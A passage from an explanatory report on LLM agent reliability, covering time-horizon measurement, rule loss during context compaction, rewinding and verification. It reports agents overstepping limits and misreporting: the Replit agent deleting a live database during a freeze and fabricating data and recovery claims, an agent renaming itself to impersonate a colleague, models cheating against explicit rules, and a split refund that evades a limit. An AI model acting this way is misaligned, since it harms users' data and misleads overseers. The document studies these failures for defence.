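Some of the failures had causes outside the agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating model. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Most of these runs are labelled in the data set as the fault of another agent, usually the one browsing the web.

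### Keeping track of the task

An agent usually keeps its work and its notes on progress in the same growing text. After hundreds of actions, it may lose track of which requirements it has met, or rely on its own earlier claim that a file exists. It can also drift from the goal it was given, for example when software compresses the text and drops an instruction.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles, each played by a language model:

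- A manager keeps a record of requirements, files and facts, and sets one subtask at a time.
- An executor carries out the subtask, starting with a fresh input that leaves out the history of earlier rounds.
- An auditor inspects the resulting files or screen without being able to change them.

The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has found evidence that it has been met, even if the executor reports that it has finished. A fresh input also keeps the details of old mistakes away from the executor, much as deleting earlier turns did in the running-total experiment.

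With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, success rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which combines work in desktop applications and the command line, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it nearly tripled, but only from 2.8% to 8.3%. Better records help an agent that can already do the separate parts of a job, but they don't give it abilities it lacks.

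### Going back to an earlier state

An agent that discovers a mistake late may have to undo hours of work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the agent's input and the files in its workspace. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

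The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that all had to be met. After each submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, including versions of the system with one part removed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
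| Without restoring the agent's input | 65.9% |
| Without the note on the failed attempt | 51.2% |

An agent that rolled its own record back to an earlier point without also restoring the files did worse than one that never rolled back. After the rollback, its input described an earlier state of the workspace that no longer matched the files.

The note on the failed attempt also gives the agent a reason to do something different after it is restored to an earlier point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of its 95 failed runs. In 56 of the others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would repeat the mistake.

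In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were damaged on purpose for testing. A wrong setting in the cataloguing tool overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent without checkpoints tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't reproduce their contents. Another restarted from the beginning each time it failed, which restored the files but threw away the finished repairs. It never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. The agent with checkpoints went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repairs and changed the setting.

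In a separate test, the researchers continued each of 50 stuck runs both with and without rewinding. With rewinding, 30% recovered, compared with 8% without it.

Most products would probably see smaller gains. The researchers wrote the tasks around operations that are hard to undo, so rewinding had more chances to help, and the agent could tell from the feedback after each submission when it was stuck. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark from another group, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

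Zhuang and colleagues' method can restore files but can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a sent message or a payment. If an agent pays a supplier and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, the payment is not reversed and the agent may pay again. Conventional software prevents double payments by attaching the same identifier to every retry of a request. This is less reliable with an agent because the model rewrites the request each time, and a retry with different details may not match the original identifier.

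In a long task, a few actions that change things outside the agent can do most of the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and restoring the agent's own state would not have undone either one.

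## How long a task agents can finish, and how often

The best-known measure of how long a task agents can finish is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that an agent completes at a given success rate. METR reports time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%.

### From human times to a fitted curve

METR first measures how long each task takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours, for the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the one shell script among four files, took a few seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program that tests stock trades run 30 times as fast.

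METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, currently six times each, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

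P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the formula treats a task's length like a chess opponent's rating, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was in practice between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, whereas Ord's half-life formula would make it about a third.

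### What the number does not mean

The hours in an eight-hour time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The long tasks METR has in mind are ones such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

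The human times are also for people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If that ratio between contractors and maintainers held elsewhere, a task at an eight-hour horizon might take an experienced employee 27 to 96 minutes.

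METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent's horizon for software is a poor guide to how long a legal or accounting task it can finish.

### The figures for November 2026

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

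Faisal doesn't give the success rate for his working-week figure, but METR's headline figures normally refer to 50%. If his figure does too, and if the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, GPT-6 Astra would finish 80% of tasks that take people roughly 7 to 10 hours.

The length of tasks that agents can finish has begun to grow faster. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

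Any one model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. The table gives METR's estimates for five models on the 228 tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
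| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the intervals widen because the best models solve nearly all of the tasks, which leaves few for measuring where they begin to fail. Of the 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's was 2.3 hours on the original set and rose by 55% when METR changed the set.

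ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ widely in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as those differences would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

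Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They found that tasks hardly get harder for models as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

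### What a 50% success rate hides

A 50% success rate is an average, so it doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Among METR's tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing each task, it would succeed six times in a row on only one task in 64. It actually did so on nearly a third of tasks. But a business can't tell from the time horizon whether a new task will be in that third.

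Many products need a success rate far above 80%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

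The choice of curve already makes it risky to extrapolate to 99%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's curve puts the 99% horizon at about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon, or 12 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly depends on time for tasks in that range, which is another reason for caution. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the other two. Even if it does, a buyer could use the trend to estimate how fast the horizon is growing but not its current length.

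### Work that is hard to check

METR's tasks have clear goals because software has to score most attempts. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. The researchers also noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without being prompted.

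Newer models still have this weakness. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but specifically on tasks with verifiable results.

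The November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find the models' test designs useful and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This is easy when software can run a program or check a proof, but much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that models may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

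### Agents in research and office work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often coding agents finished tasks that OpenAI's own researchers had delegated to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help, up from 23% in March.

Agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A team that delegated equal numbers of both would see a success rate of 52%, and changing the mix could move that rate anywhere between 25% and 79%.

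The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because researchers changed what they delegated over the same months. As they learned what agents do well, they may have delegated more of it, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. They may also have delegated harder tasks, which would make the rise understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to give the March and November agents the same tasks.

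The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

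That 65% is the share of points the models earned on Epoch's grading scheme, not the share of tasks they completed. A chart with the right data and an unreadable layout would earn some points, but an employee would still have to fix it. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, and none met the standard for employees. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, but its test covers design and planning, which METR's time horizons mostly leave out.

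### Do benchmarks overstate what agents can do?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that they do, by a very large factor. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

An agent's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it finishes 80% of the time. For the same models, Naam's benchmark estimates of this horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the companies' internal results with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. Those larger ratios imply that the 80% horizon on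 real research tasks is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam attributes the gap between benchmarks and real work to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark right or wrong. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

Naam responds to three objections. One is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure for estimating horizons, but the November figure for GPT-6 Astra gives a similar result without it. The 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours estimated above is 35 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes.

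Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable figures. Anthropic's agents may well do better on real work, but that would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse inside OpenAI than on benchmarks.

The remaining objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible, and even a modest number of these would greatly reduce the 80% horizon. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as described. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others, which it could do only if the tasks were much shorter. If the 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of the 50% horizon, it would fall by four-fifths, while the 50% horizon would fall by only a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even an agent that completed all the others would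 succeed on only 80% overall.

METR removes such tasks when it finds them. When it enlarged its task set, it dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, often because of confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. Researchers who delegate work have no such quality check, and some of their ideas will turn out not to work.

### Where the gap comes from

The headline figure of a working week is about 200 times Naam's 12 minutes, but the week probably refers to 50% success and the 12 minutes to 80%. That difference accounts for a factor of four to six. Naam avoids the mismatch by using 80% for both, which leaves a factor of 33 to 50.

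Much of the remaining gap may arise because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's September report describes tasks by how long they would take a skilled researcher. If OpenAI's internal data use the same standard as its report, and if its researchers are faster than outsiders by the factor of 5 to 18 that Kwa and colleagues found, the gap shrinks to a factor of 2 to 10. The range is wide because it is based on a small set of repairs to METR's own software.

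Messier tasks, stricter grading and impossible tasks would have to account for the rest. Their effects can't be separated with the available figures, and they overlap, since a task with an unclear goal is also harder to grade. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically, so grading probably contributes a lot. On these rough numbers, though, messiness and grading together explain less of the gap than the difference between how long an outsider and an expert take.

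The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. A working week is 13 to 20 times longer. We would expect a larger gap at 80% than at 50% if some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length.

OpenAI's results also only partly support the claim that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on benchmarks. On METR's curve, a rise in success rate from 23% to 46% at the same task length corresponds to a horizon about 3.4 times as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about fourfold in seven months. At middling success rates, OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have improved almost as fast on delegated research as models did on METR's tasks, unless researchers were also delegating easier work. The slow growth Naam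 found was at 80% success, where impossible tasks shorten the horizon most.

A business can avoid most of these conversions by testing an agent on jobs its own staff have already finished in a known time, and having the people who would use the results decide whether they are good enough.

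## Why models break instructions they can follow

A broken rule counts as an instruction-following error only if the model received the rule and could follow it, which excludes many broken rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of rule that a program can check. When the only rule was to write a sentence that correctly states its own word count, the models succeeded 22% of the time, so most of those failures show a lack of capability. Refusals don't count either, because the model doesn't attempt the task. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on achievable requests were refusals. Other requests are ambiguous. A manager who asks for "a short summary" may be disappointed to get 300 words, but that is a reasonable reading of the request.

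Output that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose is harder to classify. Suppose the agent that needs a manager's approval for refunds above £50 refunds the £80 kettle in two payments of £40. Neither payment breaks the wording, but any new employee would know that the limit covers the whole purchase. It makes sense to judge the agent by what a competent person would take the rule to require, given everything it was told. By that standard, the split refund is an error. If competent people would disagree about what the rule requires, the owner needs to rewrite it.

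Automatic tests can only check whether a response follows the wording of a rule. One of Vasileva's rules required code blocks in the response, and 82% of the responses that passed contained empty blocks. A user who wanted code would have counted those as failures.

### An instruction is more text

An instruction in a system prompt is part of the model's input text. It changes the probabilities of the words that follow, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply. An ordinary computer program, by contrast, applies a condition such as "if the refund is over £50 and no manager has approved it, stop" every time.

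In the earlier example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". An instruction never to write "all" might cut that to 0.01, but the model would still write the word about once in a hundred draws. Software that deleted "all" from the list before the draw would cut its probability to zero, and the probabilities of the other three words would rise to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14.

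*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule so simple that misunderstanding can't explain a failure. Coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, but nothing in the file checks whether they obey. McMillan's file told Claude models to begin every function, a named block of code, with a fixed comment. Without the instruction, the models never wrote the comment in 1,669 functions. With the instruction, they usually wrote it, but left it out of some functions in longer sessions.

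### Many rules at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, such as "customer" and "revenue". The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when given 500.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of the field, describes how models declined in different ways as the word list grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. Models also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words.

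Newer models do far better on this test. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI, reran it in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models scored about the same as in the first study, but current models scored 100% with 500 words, so Arize used a longer list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at almost every length up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750.

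A model that scores 99% on 5,000 words still leaves out 50 of them, and many products need every rule to hold. Including a word is also one of the easiest rules to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) mixed words to include or avoid with five stricter rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence, and counted only essays that broke no rule. The last column of the table shows how Claude Sonnet 5 would have done if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did in a set of ten.

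| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 at constant reliability per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 60% |

Claude did much worse than the figures in the last column, so adding rules must have made it less likely to follow each one, as well as giving it more chances to fail. Some of the failures may be due to inability, because it is hard to fit dozens of required words into a short essay.

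Vasileva tested 15 models on up to 12 rules at once, of more varied kinds. GPT-5.5 did best, but its chance of satisfying all the rules fell below 50% at seven rules. For 12 of the models, the chance fell below 50% at three rules or fewer. Some of the rules are artificial, such as avoiding a particular letter, and some are too hard for models even alone. But models wrote the required number of sentences every time when that was the only rule, and only 54% of the time across the whole test. That drop fits the definition of an instruction-following error, although it includes refusals and cases where a model reached its output limit before finishing its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

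Vasileva found that breaking one rule made a model only slightly more likely to break another. The exceptions were mostly pairs of rules that depend on the same feature, such as two rules about the number of sentences. Owners therefore can't solve the problem by finding and separating a few rules that interfere with each other.

Limiting where each rule applies may help models somewhat. *LIFT* (2026) tested documents in which each section has its own rules. Rules for other sections hardly affected the strongest models, but a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, got steadily worse as the number of those rules grew.

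### Rules given long before they apply

People rarely state everything they want in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce measured what happens when users give the details gradually. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a function or a database query, and split each into pieces. One piece gave the general aim, and each of the others added a detail. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

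Laban and colleagues found that 15 models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Scores fell even in conversations with only two user messages. The models' best runs were only slightly worse when the instruction came in pieces, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot, so most of the loss was in reliability. The models guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it after the user had supplied the real details.

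The conversations were simulated, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. The test was generous in counting a conversation as a success if any of the model's attempts was right. Only part of the loss comes from instruction-following errors. A final answer that ignores a condition the user has since stated is such an error, but an early guess about something the user hasn't mentioned is not.

Models also follow standing rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a test in which models must keep to rules about style, language or format for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several.

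In McMillan's 1,650 coding sessions, the odds that the agent would add a required comment fell by about 5.6% with each function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that obeyed 95% of the time on the first function would obey about 89% of the time on the fifteenth. The actual decline was less even, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. Neither the length of the instruction file, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it made a detectable difference.

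### Rules lost when the scaffold shortens the input

A model can accept only a limited amount of text. When a long session approaches that limit, most scaffolds ask a model to summarise the work so far, then delete the history and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, that rule is no longer in the model's input.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, when it received a message such as "continue," it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction.

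*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of shortening the input. Agents never broke the rules when they had the full history or a summary that kept the rules, but they broke them in 87% of runs when the summary left them out. The researchers had picked situations in which violations were likely, so the difference between the conditions is more informative than the 87% figure.

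When a product breaks its owner's rule because the rule is no longer in the model's input, the model hasn't, strictly speaking, made an instruction-following error, and the fix belongs in the scaffold.

Stronger models also drop rules when they write summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the agents were told to keep constraints in their summaries. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

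The researchers also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of them, dropping only 6% of the instructions about what to build but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from its saved files, but those files don't contain restrictions such as a ban on touching the payment system.

Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of rules, a much lower rate. They mostly used smaller models, and they inserted rules into long conversations about other subjects, which probably made the rules look unimportant.

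### Rules that conflict

Vasileva also wrote 444 requests that no response could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". Failing these is not an instruction-following error, but the models tended to break the same rule in each type of conflict. When a required word contained a banned letter, they included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers with a given total, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never produced the total. An owner who writes two conflicting rules may therefore get a consistent result, but not necessarily the one they would have chosen.

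A contradictory instruction doesn't always reduce compliance. McMillan added a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, and this had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the required comment.

Rules can also conflict with the goal of a task. In Salle and colleagues' test, copying the original program would have been an easy way to reproduce its behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rules against cheating in most of its runs. The models began cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the input, so losing the rules can't explain why they started.

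### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was to change nothing, but Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

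When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had "panicked" and had ignored a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent also made up reports and user data, and falsely said that the database could not be recovered. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores the database, and according to Vanlightly, who blogs about software, Lemkin used it to get the data back.

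The agent broke the freeze by deleting the database. Its claim that recovery was impossible was a separate error, a hallucination. Its statement about panic is weak evidence of a cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The statement also doesn't show whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's input when the agent ran the command. Compaction could have removed it during more than a week of work, or the model could have broken the rule while it was still in the input.

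Both explanations point to the same repair, which is to limit what the agent can do to the live database. The freeze existed only as text, while the agent had working access to that database. With a read-only login, its delete command would have returned an error. Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion, so there had been some warning. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollback among the changes Replit made afterwards.

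### Making a rule more likely to hold

Reasoning before answering helps models follow some rules and makes them worse at following others. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on 541 prompts with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model obeyed every rule by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. With reasoning on, compliance rose by about 5 points for rules that involve counting or organising the whole answer, and fell by 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as using no commas.

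Much of that fall came from changes in answer length. Among answers of similar length, the loss on exact form was only about 2 points. The result may not carry over to the strongest models, because the models tested are small and reasoning didn't lower the overall score of any of four models from another family. In Vasileva's test, telling three models to plan before writing gave no consistent benefit.

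Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models on rules that a program can check. For rules that need judgment, a second model can grade the response against a list of criteria. Kutomanov reports that this kind of training raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on a test of complex instructions by 6.7 points. The empty code blocks show a risk of this method, because training would reward them if the program accepted them.

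Repeating the rules is easy and often works. In one test Kutomanov describes, models followed 81% of the requirements at the first turn of a conversation and 64% at the twentieth. Restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share they followed by an average of 22 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, restating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is still too many for people who rely on their email.

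Wang and colleagues also built a separate list of rules. A small model reads each user message and copies any standing rule to the list, which the software adds to the input after every compaction. The list kept more than 90% of the rules. When models had to choose between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

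Developers can also train models to prioritize instructions by source, so that the owner's system prompt outranks the customer's messages, which outrank text returned by tools. McMillan cites research that found such hierarchies unreliable, with models responding more to signs of authority or expertise than to the formal ranking. A customer who claims to be the regional manager might therefore get the model to break the owner's instructions.

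Forced output formats give a firmer guarantee. Before each draw, the software removes every token that would break the format, as in the example of deleting "all" from the list. A program that needs an order number and an amount in fixed fields will always receive them, unless the answer is cut off. But the amount may still be wrong, because the format doesn't determine which number the model puts in the field.

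### Moving a rule into code

The most dependable fix is to enforce the rule in software instead of relying on the model to obey it. A shop can build its £50 limit into the refund tool, which then rejects any request that would take the order's total refunds above £50 without a manager's approval. Checking the total also prevents the agent from splitting the kettle refund. The approval has to come from the manager's own login, because an agent that can fill in an "approved" field may do so itself. The same limit has to apply to every way of issuing a refund, since an agent that can edit the payments database directly can bypass the refund tool.

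The table shows how far this can go for some typical rules.

| Rule | What code can enforce | What is left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing during a freeze | Read-only access | Nothing, if the restriction covers every route |
| Begin every function with a set comment | A check that rejects code without it | Nothing |
| Verify identity before changing a booking | The booking tool stays locked until the check succeeds | Noticing that a caller who passed the check seems to be an impostor |
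| Never promise a delivery date | A filter for dates and common phrases | Promises in other words, such as "before your party" |
| Be patient with upset customers | Almost nothing | The whole rule |

Code can enforce a rule only if the owner can define a violation exactly and the software can detect it as it happens. Limits on amounts, access and the order of steps usually qualify. Many instructions about what to leave alone are limits of this kind. Summaries often drop these instructions during compaction, but they still apply if permissions enforce them.

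Rules about meaning can't be moved in this way. Vasileva had to leave coherence, informativeness, consistent tone and factual accuracy out of the test because no simple program can check them. Nor can a simple program check many instructions about how to work, such as "ask if the request is unclear" or "prefer the simplest repair".

Code that approximates such a rule will also block acceptable output. A furniture shop could stop its chatbot from making false promises about guarantees by blocking every reply that contains the word "guarantee", but the chatbot then couldn't tell a customer how long a chair's guarantee lasts.

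## Checking the output before it is used

The furniture shop could compare each reply with its own records instead of blocking every reply that contains the word "guarantee". If the chatbot offers a five-year guarantee and the product database lists two years, the software holds the reply back. A verifier like this works whether the wrong figure came from a hallucination, an earlier mistake or an ignored rule. But it has to catch the errors the model actually makes, and someone has to act on what it finds.

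### Exact checks

Some checks give a definite answer. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Software tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. A database constraint rejects any record that breaks a stated condition, such as a booking for a customer number that doesn't exist.

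An exact check makes even an unreliable model useful. If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of twenty, sixty independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the proof checker will identify it.

An exact check gives a definite result, but it often tests something narrower than what the user cares about. A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A billing program can pass all its tests and still charge no tax on 29 February if no test uses that date. A database will accept a booking for the wrong customer as long as that customer exists. For a summary or a legal memo, exact checks cover only a small part of what could be wrong, and a person or another model has to judge the rest.

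### What a second opinion is worth

Judges make mistakes, so a builder may ask several and go with the majority. Suppose three checkers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If all three checkers err on the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the two extra checkers add nothing. The table also includes an intermediate scenario, where half of each checker's errors are on cases that all three get wrong.

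| Checkers | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 10% |

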